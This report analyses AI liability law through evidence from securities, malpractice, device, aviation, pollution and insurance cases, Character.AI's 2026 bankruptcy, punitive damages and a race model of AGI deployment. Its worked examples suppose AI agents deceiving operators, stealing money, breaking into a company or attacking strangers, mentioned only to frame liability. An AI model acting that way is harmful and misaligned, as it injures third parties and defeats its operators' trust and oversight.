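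The best evidence that companies behaved worse once investors found it harder to sue comes from a dispute over how to read the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. In 1999 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled in *In re Silicon Graphics* that investors had to allege facts showing "deliberate recklessness", a stricter standard than courts elsewhere applied. Justin Hopkins (2018), in *Do Securities Class Actions Deter Misreporting?*, compared companies in the western states with those in the rest of the country and found that misreporting became more common in the western states after the ruling.

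Joel Houston and colleagues studied the same ruling in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2019) and found that affected companies also published fewer forecasts of their own earnings. They concluded that the threat of lawsuits had encouraged companies to tell investors more. This is evidence against the worry that liability discourages disclosure, although companies can be sued for hiding a poor forecast, and AI developers may not face similar suits for withholding a bad safety test.

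These are the only studies considered here in which people suing large companies faced a stricter requirement to show the companies' state of mind. They concern written statements that executives usually review, so knowledge is easier to establish than in a case about an unexpected model failure. The Act also changed several other rules. In addition, the western states had many technology companies whose share prices soared and crashed around the time of the 1999 ruling. This is a serious problem because companies may misreport more during a boom whatever the law says.

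### What carries over to a few large AI developers

Where these studies found an effect, it was usually modest. Staff hours in nursing homes fell by 2.5 per cent, traffic deaths rose by perhaps 6 per cent and preventable hospital injuries rose by at most 16 per cent. The effect was much larger in the running example, where expected harm was four times as high under a recklessness rule as under negligence. That example covered one decision by one developer, for whom the safeguard was either worth buying or not. Across a whole industry, many companies would buy the safeguard under both rules and some would buy it under neither, so the average effect would be smaller.

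There are reasons to expect developers to respond more strongly than doctors do:

- Insurance pays for most malpractice, and a careless doctor's premiums barely rise. A developer that pays claims from its own funds bears the cost of its own mistakes.
- A company with a legal department is more likely than an individual to know when the law has changed.
- Doctors who lose the fear of lawsuits still answer to a licensing board, which can end their careers. American AI developers need no licence.
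- More care often earns a hospital more money, while testing a model for danger to strangers usually brings a developer only cost and delay.

Nursing homes are a better comparison than emergency rooms because, like AI developers, they are companies deciding whether to pay for something that mainly protects other people. But the similarity is limited, because nursing homes work under detailed staffing and inspection rules, which may have kept the fall in staffing small.

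Other differences would make developers less responsive to liability rules. The leading companies compete to release first, and the profits from a successful model may be so large that expected damages hardly affect the decision to release. Some of their leaders also say they worry about catastrophe, apart from any liability for it. If they act on that worry, they will take many precautions under any rule, as the volunteers in the laboratory did.

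These findings are hardest to apply to AI disasters, because the studies all count fairly common events, such as infections, crashes, spills and missed shifts. A rule might reduce everyday accidents by a tenth but do much more, or nothing, to prevent an accident that could kill thousands. A company learns about common accidents from its own claims, but it may have to imagine a rare one before it happens. For rare accidents, the fault standard could matter less than whether anyone at the company takes the possibility seriously.

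Researchers will also struggle to repeat these studies on AI developers. There are thousands of nursing homes but only a handful of companies training the most advanced models. Suppose those companies had 20 serious incidents a year between them, and a new rule prevented 16 per cent. The count would fall by about three, but chance alone would typically move it by four or five from year to year. Developers also release the same model in most states, so a strict law in one state may change behaviour in all of them and leave no comparison group.

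Deployers would be easier to study. If New Jersey passed its chatbot bill, researchers could compare how carefully shops and clinics set up their chatbots there and across the river in Pennsylvania. Researchers could also learn from the new European directive. If developers start delaying some features in Europe, or releasing them there with more safeguards than in the United States, researchers could see which precautions companies take when victims no longer have to prove fault. They would still have to separate the directive's effect from that of the EU's other AI rules.

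## Whether liability holds back useful AI

A developer that has to pay for the harm its models do may hold back a model that would have done more good than harm. Critics of liability bills often make this argument loosely. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory Regime* warns that the AI LEAD Act would make developers spend on safety the time and money that could have kept American AI ahead. That is no loss if the safety is worth the time and money. A stronger argument is that a developer may hold back a beneficial model because it cannot charge for some of the benefits.

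### A worthwhile release that loses money

In the running example, a developer that pays for all the harm holds back a release worth $20 million to it, because the safeguard costs $15 million and the remaining expected harm is $10 million. Holding it back is the right result only if nobody else benefits from the release.

Suppose the release is also worth $10 million to people who pay nothing for it, such as researchers who build on the model or patients whose doctor learned something from it. The release now brings $30 million of benefits for $25 million of costs, a gain to society of $5 million, and strict liability prevents it. (The $10 million should include only benefits that no rival would supply. If a competitor is about to launch a similar model, society loses little when this one stays unreleased.)

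Society gains from a release if revenue plus outside benefits exceeds the cost of the safeguard plus the remaining harm. A developer under strict liability ignores the outside benefits. A careful developer under negligence ignores the remaining harm as well, and these two errors can cancel out.

| Benefits to others | Revenue above which society gains | Rule under which the developer releases at the same point |
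|---|---|---|
| None | $25 million | Strict liability, if every victim recovers |
| $4 million | $21 million | Strict liability, if victims recover 60 per cent of the time |
| $10 million | $15 million | Negligence |

This argument does not support a recklessness rule. Under that rule, the developer would skip the safeguard, and the $40 million in expected harm would exceed the $30 million in benefits.

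Nobody has measured how much AI models benefit people other than their developers, but for innovation in general such benefits seem to be large. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers. However, developers also do not bear all the harm they cause, such as the pressure a release puts on rivals to rush.

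### Paying for the benefit instead of excusing the harm

Herbosch suggests combining strict liability with public subsidies, which is one way to keep liability from holding back useful AI. With a $10 million subsidy or prize, the developer in the example would make $5 million if it bought the safeguard and lose $10 million if it did not, so it would release the model with the safeguard. Excusing the developer from liability for the remaining harm would produce the same profit, but strangers would bear the loss. Immunity is also poorly targeted, because it is worth most to the developers whose models do the most damage.

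But such payments seldom exist. To set one, officials would have to estimate a model's benefits before anyone knew how people would use it, which is about as hard as setting the tax on AI risk that Weil rejected. A legislature could also impose the liability without ever creating the prizes.

Governments have occasionally done something similar. Amy Finkelstein studied three policies that made existing vaccines more profitable and found a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new ones, according to *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019). One of the policies protected manufacturers from lawsuits and the other two increased demand, so the overall result does not show that subsidies work better than immunity.

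### What happened to research and new products

Liability can encourage innovation as well as discourage it. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, an essay on AI and liability, set out a simple model in which a company decides how hard to work on a new product. Its best effort, measured as the chance that the research succeeds, is

x = (b_N − b_O) + (r_O − r_N)H

Here b is a product's profit before liability, r is the chance that it injures someone, and H is the expected liability cost of an injury. N and O stand for the new and old products. Suppose the new product adds 0.3 to profit before liability and cuts the chance of injury from 0.2 to 0.1. Doubling H from 1 to 2 then raises effort from 0.4 to 0.5. If the new product instead raised the chance of injury to 0.3, doubling H would cut effort from 0.2 to 0.1.

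Liability encourages a company to release a safer product only if the company already pays for injuries caused by the product it replaces. A firm launching its first self-driving car pays when the car hits someone but saves nothing when the car replaces a worse human driver. Liability may therefore discourage the firm from releasing the car even if it would make people safer.

The first large study found that liability mostly encouraged research. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the early 1980s, using their spending on liability insurance to measure liability costs. At their average level, these costs raised research spending relative to sales by 15 per cent, and they reduced it only when they were very high. But the study compared companies at one time, and the link may arise because inventive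 companies make riskier products that cost more to insure.

In a later study, which their essay summarises, Galasso and Luo followed states from 1985 to 2005 and found that caps on malpractice damages were associated with a 15 per cent fall in medical device patents. Doctors who feared lawsuits less probably had less reason to buy equipment that helped them avoid mistakes. The most valuable patents did not decline, so the loss to patients may have been proportionately smaller. The study gives some support to the RISE Act's assumption that professionals who remain liable will demand safer AI.

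#### When a supplier walks away

The clearest case of liability suppressing innovation began with Vitek, a maker of jaw implants that went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material. DuPont won every case, but the litigation took ten years and cost over $40 million. Its revenue from these implants had been a few thousand dollars. Many large suppliers stopped selling to implant makers.

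Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, which had safety problems of their own. After 1990, patents for the remaining implants fell by 36 per cent relative to other devices. American firms cut back more than foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials outside the United States. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the value of any injuries that patients avoided. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making an implant, and patenting recovered gradually after another four or five years.

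Galasso and Luo think the same could happen in AI, where start-ups depend on a few large suppliers. A model developer might refuse a customer whose small medical app earns the developer $10,000 a year but could expose it to a $50 million suit. An exemption like the one in 1998 would suit a case like that of Ramakrishnan's university, which badly fine-tunes someone else's model. It would be much harder to justify when the developer's own training produced the harmful behaviour, because DuPont had only sold a material.

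#### When the maker itself is sued

Suits against the manufacturer seem to do less lasting damage. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. While a maker faced mass litigation over one type of device, it was about 40 per cent less likely to apply for approval of a new product of that type. Its rivals in the same market also cut back, though by less. The decline did not spread to other types of device, and it ended soon after the litigation did. Patenting did not slow, and the devices that companies introduced during and after the suits were safer.

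The litigation lasted seven years on average, which would be a very long pause for an AI developer. Device makers wait partly because a redesign can help prove that the original was defective. AI developers may be less willing to wait, since they compete to release first. OpenAI, for example, has kept releasing models since the Raine family sued it in August 2025.

Removing liability can also change what companies sell. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred many state-law claims over devices that had passed the federal regulator's strictest review. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (2020) found that approvals then rose in high-risk product categories relative to low-risk ones. Some of the additional devices may have been valuable treatments that companies had been afraid to sell, and others may have been too dangerous, but a count of approvals doesn't show how many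 were of each kind.

Courts may be harsher on new products because their risks are unfamiliar. In an experiment by Viscusi, judges preferred older products with known hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* argues that this bias could keep safer inventions off the market. The bias would probably matter less under full strict liability, where liability doesn't depend on whether a jury approves of the company's choice.

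### The 1994 law on small aircraft

American makers of small planes shipped 18,000 aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. They blamed the decline on lawsuits, which could be brought over a plane of any age. Cessna, which stopped making single-engine piston planes in 1986, had to defend a suit over one that was 47 years old. According to Rodriguez, in *Tort Reform & GARA*, Beech studied 203 crashes and reported that federal investigators had blamed none of them on a design or manufacturing defect, yet it spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim. But Beech also took more than 25 years to acknowledge a defect in the tail of one of its planes.

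In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which barred most suits against manufacturers over accidents more than 18 years after they delivered the plane. Cessna resumed production, and the industry's shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000. That was still only 16 per cent of the 1978 figure, which weakens the common claim that the recovery proves liability had crippled the industry. The average price of a new piston aircraft also rose by 25 per cent after inflation between 1994 and 1999. Experts consulted for *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, rated the law as the main cause of the recovery in manufacturing, but also credited a strong economy and a new way of sharing ownership of business planes. The government also helped by starting a joint programme with industry and universities in 1994 to develop better aircraft technology.

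Liability can make flying more dangerous if it reduces sales of new planes, because people keep flying old ones. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, estimated that liability costs cut sales of new planes by 90 per cent, and that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. But GAO found that recessions, cheap used planes and waning interest in flying also reduced sales, which makes it hard to blame liability for the whole fall.

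*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) used the same law to study pilots and owners. A manufacturer cannot redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so any sudden change in safety at that age probably comes from the people who fly it. Accidents fell by about 11 per cent once owners and passengers could no longer sue the manufacturer, or by 13.6 per cent in the published version, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Pilots also flew much less at night. Like the evidence from coal mines, this suggests that people take more care when they can recover less in damages, but it offers little evidence about innovation.

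The 1994 law left manufacturers fully liable for new designs. An 18-year limit would give AI developers almost no relief, since they replace their models within months. A model with published weights is the closest parallel to an old plane, because people can use it for years and the developer cannot fix it. A time limit might make sense for such models. It could also push claims onto others, as happened in aviation, where insurance rates tripled for some maintenance shops after lawyers turned to them.

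### What Section 230 can and cannot prove

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Both sides of the debate over AI liability cite it. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball lists online communication, Covid vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone towers as innovations that benefited from limits on liability. In *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) accept that many people credit Section 230 with making the modern internet possible. But Schonander and MacCarthy blame it for letting platforms spread disinformation and harm children's mental health, and call it a mistake that legislators should not repeat with AI.

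Neither essay offers data. The legal effect of Section 230 is well established. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the immunity applied even after a victim had told the company about a false post. American social media companies grew enormous under this rule, but nobody knows how large they would have become without it, or how much less harm they would have done. Section 230 applied nationwide when the commercial web was only a few years old, so researchers have no obvious group of unprotected American companies to compare with them.

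Ball's list is also weak because it contains only successes. A fair test would count the technologies that failed with protection from liability and those that did well without it. Cars, for example, spread across America while courts were making their manufacturers easier to sue.

Section 230 also gives companies more protection than any of the AI bills. SB 3444 would have left a reckless developer liable, whereas Section 230 protects a website that knowingly leaves a defamatory post up. In 2000, the European Union chose something closer to a knowledge requirement, protecting hosts only if they removed illegal material promptly after learning of it. Because Section 230 covers other people's words, it is a reasonable analogy for criminals misusing a model but a poor one for a developer's own agents breaking into a company. Schonander and MacCarthy report general agreement that Section 230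 does not protect the makers of generative AI, because their models help to produce the content.

### The "uneasy case" against product liability

Economists have also questioned whether product liability is worth its cost. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that companies selling well-known products already have reasons to make them safe, because customers stop buying products that hurt people and regulators set minimum standards. Liability raises prices to cover legal expenses as well as injuries, so it may discourage too many purchases. Many victims already have insurance. Studies of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine had not found that liability made them noticeably safer.

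Polinsky and Shavell weigh these modest benefits against the finding that delivering a dollar to a victim takes more than a dollar in legal expenses on average. At that rate, getting $10 million to the victims in the running example would take over $10 million in legal expenses, and a release worth $5 million to society would become a loss of more than $5 million. Full strict liability would reverse that result only if it were much cheaper to run.

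In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied that three products were far too few to support such a sweeping conclusion, and that failing to detect an effect on safety does not show there was none. They also rejected the idea that product liability exists only to reduce accidents and pay medical bills. In their view, it gives an injured person the power to hold a company accountable for a wrong, whether or not a regulator acts. This second argument is stronger for negligence and defective products than for strict liability, under which the company may have done nothing wrong.

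Polinsky and Shavell limited their case against product liability to products for which market forces and regulation are strong, and accepted that liability may be desirable where they are weak. A popular chatbot partly fits their description, because parents who read about suicides linked to it can choose a competitor. An agent that attacks strangers does not fit it, because the victims are not customers and the developer needs no licence.

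## Harms too large for a developer to pay

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that the developer can pay whatever a court awards. But a company with $400 million cannot pay $1 billion, and once it has lost everything, a bigger accident costs it nothing more. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Shavell showed in 1986 that a judgment-proof company takes too little care. It also takes on too many risky projects, because it weighs their benefits against what it could lose, which is less than the harm it could do.

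### How limited assets change the release decision

In the running example, a $15 million safeguard cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 4 to 1 per cent. Suppose enforcement is certain, but the developer has only $400 million. Under strict liability, the safeguard saves the developer an expected 3 per cent of $400 million, or $12 million, so the developer does not buy it. Under negligence, the safeguard frees the developer from liability, which saves an expected 4 per cent of $400 million, or $16 million, so the developer buys it.

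For the safeguard to be worth buying, the developer needs assets of at least $500 million under strict liability ($15 million ÷ 0.03) and $375 million under negligence ($15 million ÷ 0.04). Companies with assets between those amounts would therefore have reason to buy it under negligence but not under strict liability. Negligence would lose this advantage if courts made a careless developer pay only for the accidents that the safeguard would have prevented, because it would then also require $500 million. With the less certain enforcement assumed earlier, the figures rise to about $833 million and $781 million, which narrows the gap to about $52 million. A recklessness rule under which victims win 30 per cent of the time would not work however rich the developer was, because its expected damages would never exceed $12 million.

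Limited assets also affect whether the developer releases the model at all. The table assumes that enforcement is certain and that the release earns $20 million before the cost of the safeguard.

| Developer's assets | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | Releases without the safeguard | Releases without the safeguard |
| $400 million | Releases without the safeguard | Releases with the safeguard |
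| $600 million | Does not release | Releases with the safeguard |
| $1 billion | Does not release | Releases with the safeguard |

Strict liability stops this harmful release if the developer has $600 million. If the developer has only $400 million, strict liability leads to the worst result, an unprotected release. The developer then earns $4 million after expected damages, while strangers face $40 million of expected harm.

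A $1 billion accident would not bankrupt the largest developers. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025. But a company with $400 billion could no more pay for a $1 trillion disaster than one with $400 million could pay for a $1 billion accident. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated the cost of COVID-19 to the United States alone at $16 trillion, and an engineered pandemic is one of the disasters that supporters of strict liability fear most. A company's valuation would also collapse after such a disaster, leaving less money for victims.

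### Evidence from polluters

In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied how limited liability affects pollution. American law makes polluters pay to clean up hazardous sites regardless of fault, but a subsidiary may not have enough money. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to collect from the parent company. Some federal courts had already taken that approach, so the ruling changed the law more in some places than in others. Where the ruling gave parent companies more protection, their subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 per cent. The subsidiaries were investing less in pollution control and did not seem to be producing more.

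A developer could similarly put its riskiest model in a subsidiary with few assets. Lawmakers who wanted strict liability to work would then have to decide when the parent company must pay for harm the subsidiary causes.

Judson Boomhower studied the opposite change in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). Small oil and gas producers in Texas had often gone bankrupt and left the state to plug their abandoned wells. In the early 2000s Texas began requiring all producers to post a bond or similar guarantee. Roughly one producer in twenty left the industry at once. These were mostly small and tended to have poor environmental records. The small producers that stayed abandoned fewer wells and broke fewer water protection rules, and larger companies took over most of the lost production.

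Both studies suggest that companies take more care when they have more to lose, even if the fault standard stays the same. The Texas result is more encouraging for AI because it shows that a legislature can fix the problem. But a bond company can estimate the cost of plugging a well far more easily than the cost of an AI disaster.

### The bankruptcy of Character Technologies

An AI company can become judgment-proof without causing a catastrophe. Character Technologies, the company that Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Investors had once valued it at $2.5 billion, but it now estimated its assets and liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, according to The News International's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to $20M disney asset sale* (2026). The company blamed the price of computing power and AI staff as well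 as lawsuits, and it had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*.

Character.AI and Google agreed in principle in January to settle several families' lawsuits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Nine months later, five of these settlements were neither final nor paid (F-NEWS, *Character.AI ist insolvent*, citing Reuters). Bankruptcy generally halts private lawsuits against the company and turns the people suing into creditors. Unless insurance covers their claims, they have to share what is left with the company's other creditors. Families with claims against Google are much better off, because Google can pay and the bankruptcy does not automatically protect it.

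On 2 December the company announced that, after an auction, a new company called Smirks and Pangs would buy the app and business for $24.7 million in cash (CNA, *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*), and Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. Both sales still needed court approval at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). If creditors were owed $100 million and had only this $44.7 million to share, they would receive less than 45 cents on the dollar, and secured lenders and the bankruptcy lawyers would be paid first.

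Victims will probably not be able to pursue the buyers for past injuries. The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11* (2026) explains that such a sale can protect a buyer from claims over the seller's conduct but not over its own, so the new owner can be liable if the chatbots injure someone after the sale. State governments can keep seeking court orders against dangerous practices, but they can collect a money judgment from the company's remaining property only through the bankruptcy process.

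Character.AI's most valuable asset was probably its staff, whom creditors cannot sell. Disney hired 66 of the company's 86 employees and expects to pay them $180 million over three years, nine times the price of the licence, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. Disney also insisted that the technology deal go through bankruptcy because of the company's legal risks and shrinking cash, according to Business Standard's *Disney offers jobs to Character.AI staff after chatbot startup's bankruptcy*. Two years earlier, Google had paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and rehire its founders, and much of that money went to shareholders. An AI company can therefore be worth billions to its investors and later have little that a victim can collect.

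Liability reduced what the remaining owners could get. Before the filing, the company's bankers approached 28 possible buyers, who liked the product but were put off by the lawsuits and investigations, National Law Review reports. That does not pay the families, but it may make investors in the next chatbot company more careful.

### Charging for disasters through smaller accidents

Weil proposes that courts use punitive damages to charge a developer for the risk of a disaster that could not be compensated, when a smaller accident reveals that risk.

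Suppose that releasing a model creates a one-in-a-million chance of a $100 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $100 million. The flaw that could cause the disaster also has a 1 per cent chance of causing an ordinary accident, such as an agent deceiving its operator and stealing money. To make the developer's expected payment $100 million, a court would have to award $10 billion in punitive damages for the ordinary accident ($100 million ÷ 0.01), on top of compensation for the theft. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness. Weil would drop that requirement because he wants the damages to put a price on the risk.

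In *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* (1998), Polinsky and Shavell give a different reason for awarding more than the victim's loss. They argue that damages should also cover the injuries a company causes but doesn't pay for. If it pays for only one in four of the $100,000 injuries it causes, each award should be $400,000, of which $300,000 is punitive. In the running example, victims recover 60 per cent of the time, so the award for a $1 billion accident would be about $1.67 billion.

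Under this approach, a company that could not have escaped liability owes no punitive damages. Polinsky and Shavell saw no need for them after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, because nobody could have overlooked it. Weil would want them after an equally conspicuous AI accident if it showed that something much worse could have happened. Researchers have used a sample of hospital records to estimate how many injuries go unpunished, but they cannot count disasters that have never happened, so Weil's damages are harder to calculate.

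#### Estimating the risk

A jury that put the chance of the $100 trillion disaster at one in ten million would award $1 billion, and one that put it at one in 100,000 would award $100 billion. AI experts' estimates differ by more than this factor of 100. This is awkward for Weil, who rejected a tax on AI risk for a similar reason. A court would at least make its estimate after an accident had shown how the model fails, but it would still have to guess how likely the same failing was to cause a disaster.

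#### Constitutional limits

In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the theft cost its victims $10 million, that would limit the punitive award to about $90 million. The developer would then expect to pay less than $1 million for a risk that costs the world $100 million. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from punishing a company directly for harm to people outside the case, who would include almost everyone a disaster could hurt.

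The best precedent for Weil's argument is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993). The Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because TXO's scheme could have done much more damage. But that potential damage was far easier to estimate than the harms Weil is concerned with, and much of it would have fallen on Alliance, the company that received the award.

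#### Preventing the wrong accidents

Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a disaster less likely. Suppose the award stays at $10 billion, and a $5 million filter cuts the chance of the ordinary accident from 1 to 0.1 per cent but leaves the chance of disaster unchanged. A $30 million improvement in training would halve both chances.

| What the developer buys | Its cost | Expected punitive damages | Total |
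|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| The filter | $5 million | $10 million | $15 million |
| Better training | $30 million | $50 million | $80 million |
| Both | $35 million | $5 million | $40 million |

The developer buys only the filter, and the expected loss from disasters stays at $100 million. The risk of disaster may even become harder to notice, because the filter removes most of the warnings.

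In theory, the court could correct this by raising the award to $100 billion, since the filter makes the ordinary accident ten times rarer. The filter would then save the developer nothing, while better training would still save it $50 million. But the court would have to know that the filter had hidden the problem without solving it. Weil recognises the difficulty and would award more where preventing the ordinary accident also makes a disaster less likely. This may apply to a model that deceives its operators, because the same tendency could be dangerous on a larger scale, but probably not to one that carelessly deletes files.

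Punitive damages do not solve the judgment-proof problem by themselves. A developer with $2 billion can lose only $2 billion, so it would expect to pay $20 million for the $100 million risk, however much the jury awarded. This is another reason for Weil's insurance requirement. Some states, including California and New York, do not let companies insure against punitive damages, so they would have to change their rules for the insurance to cover them.

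### When compulsory insurance makes a developer careful

A legislature can also require companies to have a minimum level of assets before they take the risk. Shavell (2005) compares this requirement with compulsory insurance. An asset requirement would exclude a small company even if its work was worth more than the harm it might do. Compulsory insurance would let that company go ahead if it could afford the premium.

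Suppose the developer with $400 million had to insure against the full $1 billion. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be $40 million without the safeguard and $10 million with it. The developer would save $30 million by spending $15 million, so it would buy the safeguard. But this works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is in place. If every developer paid the same premium, buying the safeguard would save nothing. The developer would then have less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, when it stood to gain at least $12 million from the safeguard under strict liability.

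### The nuclear model

The best-known law of this kind covers American nuclear power. In the 1950s companies did not want to build reactors if one accident could ruin them, and insurers would not cover the whole risk. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The system that developed from it has these features:

- **Liability is in effect strict.** After a serious accident, the reactor's operator gives up its main defences, including that it was not at fault.
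- **The operator's cover pays for everyone.** It protects the companies that designed and built the reactor as well, so victims do not need to work out which of them was responsible. Many other countries go further and make the operator the only company that victims can sue.
- **Liability has a cap.** Each site carries $500 million of insurance. If that runs out, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion.

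The largest test of the American system so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, for which insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Compensation for the Fukushima disaster has passed 10 trillion yen, several times the most the American system could pay. If damages exceeded that cap, victims would depend on Congress for further compensation.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes a similar system for frontier AI. Developers would be strictly and exclusively liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Including near misses would let insurers and courts act on some warnings before a disaster. Ordinary accidents would stay under existing law. Developers would have to buy insurance, with a cap set well above what they could pay themselves.

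Like Weil, Trout wants compulsory insurance partly because developers may underestimate the danger. An insured developer has to pay a premium now, rather than rely on its own optimistic guess about a future lawsuit. Trout also expects insurers to study how AI accidents happen, inspect developers and lobby for stricter rules.

Ordinary insurers often neglect such work because their competitors would share the benefits. Trout expects this to be less of a problem with AI, since insurers would have to pool their money to cover such large losses and so would hardly compete. Nuclear insurers already pool their money and send their own engineers to inspect plants. The nuclear power industry also inspects its own members through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the federal regulator,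 which led to the removal of two top executives.

This evidence about inspection is encouraging, but nuclear plants also have a powerful federal regulator, so it is hard to credit insurance alone. Inspectors can learn a plant's design over decades but would have far less time with each AI model. An AI release also has no fixed location that limits how many people it can hurt.

Exclusive liability could make deployers less careful. Under Trout's system, the power company that removed a model's safeguards in the earlier example would owe nothing for a resulting catastrophe. A nuclear operator controls its own plant, but an AI developer may know little about how its customers use a model.

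A liability cap has the same effect on incentives as limited assets. In the running example, a cap of $400 million on a $1 billion accident would again make the safeguard not worth buying under strict liability. The cap would have to be at least $500 million, half the harm, for the safeguard to be worth buying. Trout argues that raising a cap far above $200 billion would probably lead developers to develop less AI without making them more careful. Supporters of full strict liability would consider that reduction one of its purposes.

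Insurers probably could not provide anything like $200 billion either. After nearly seventy years of insuring nuclear sites, they offer $500 million per site. Trout would have a government insurance scheme cover the risks that the market cannot. Taxpayers would then bear the largest losses, and officials would have to set the price of the insurance.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Some insurers are moving to exclude AI-related claims from their policies. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked state regulators to approve such exclusions. One from W. R. Berkley would exclude claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. In January 2026, the firm that writes standard policy forms for much of the American industry introduced optional wording that excludes injuries arising from generative AI.

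Other companies sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London for losses when a chatbot or other AI tool performs badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded the same year, audits AI agents against a safety standard and arranges up to $50 million of insurance for those that pass. This is close to the kind of insurance that could make developers more careful, because the company checks precautions before it offers a policy.

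These sums are far below what a catastrophe would cost. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover less than a third of the cost of the accident in the running example.

Insurers also worry about many losses happening at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses caused by the same mistake. Insurers normally rely on only a few of their customers having large losses in any one year. If 10,000 businesses use the same model, a single flaw could cause losses at all of them in the same week.

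### A race in which everyone shares the disaster

Even a developer that expects to suffer in a disaster may release a dangerous system if it thinks a rival is about to do the same. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two developers to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. The first to deploy pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If it is unsafe, both developers lose D. In the simplest version, the loser of the race gets no share of the prize, so the payoffs are

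first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same for both options, so it does not affect the developer's choice. The developer prefers to go first whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

If π is 90 per cent, I is $10 billion and D is $500 billion, each developer will race for any prize above about $11 billion. Deployment is worthwhile for the winner, compared with nobody deploying, only if the prize exceeds about $67 billion. For the two developers together, the prize must exceed about $122 billion, because a disaster would harm both. Tan calls the range between $11 billion and $67 billion the "suicide region".

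Developers who think they are safer than their rivals have even more reason to hurry. If a developer believes its own system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 88 per cent, deploying first seems to avoid $10 billion of expected loss. That covers the whole cost of deploying, so the developer would race even if winning were worth nothing.

The result depends on assuming that the rival will deploy if the developer waits. If each could be confident that the other would wait, waiting would prevent the disaster. The model therefore describes developers who believe they cannot rely on each other to wait, but it does not show that this belief is justified.

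Liability that falls only on the developer that deploys does not cancel out. In Tan's formula, that developer pays if its system turns out to be unsafe, and the right amount is 2D, or $1 trillion in this example. The race would then start only at $122 billion, the point at which deployment is worthwhile for the two developers together. The model leaves out people outside the race, so the liability would have to be larger if a disaster also hurt them.

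Tan accepts that no company could pay 2D if D were the cost of global ruin, and after a disaster on that scale there might be no court left to collect it. The developer would therefore have to deposit the money before deploying, either in escrow or through a catastrophe bond. It would forfeit the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed.

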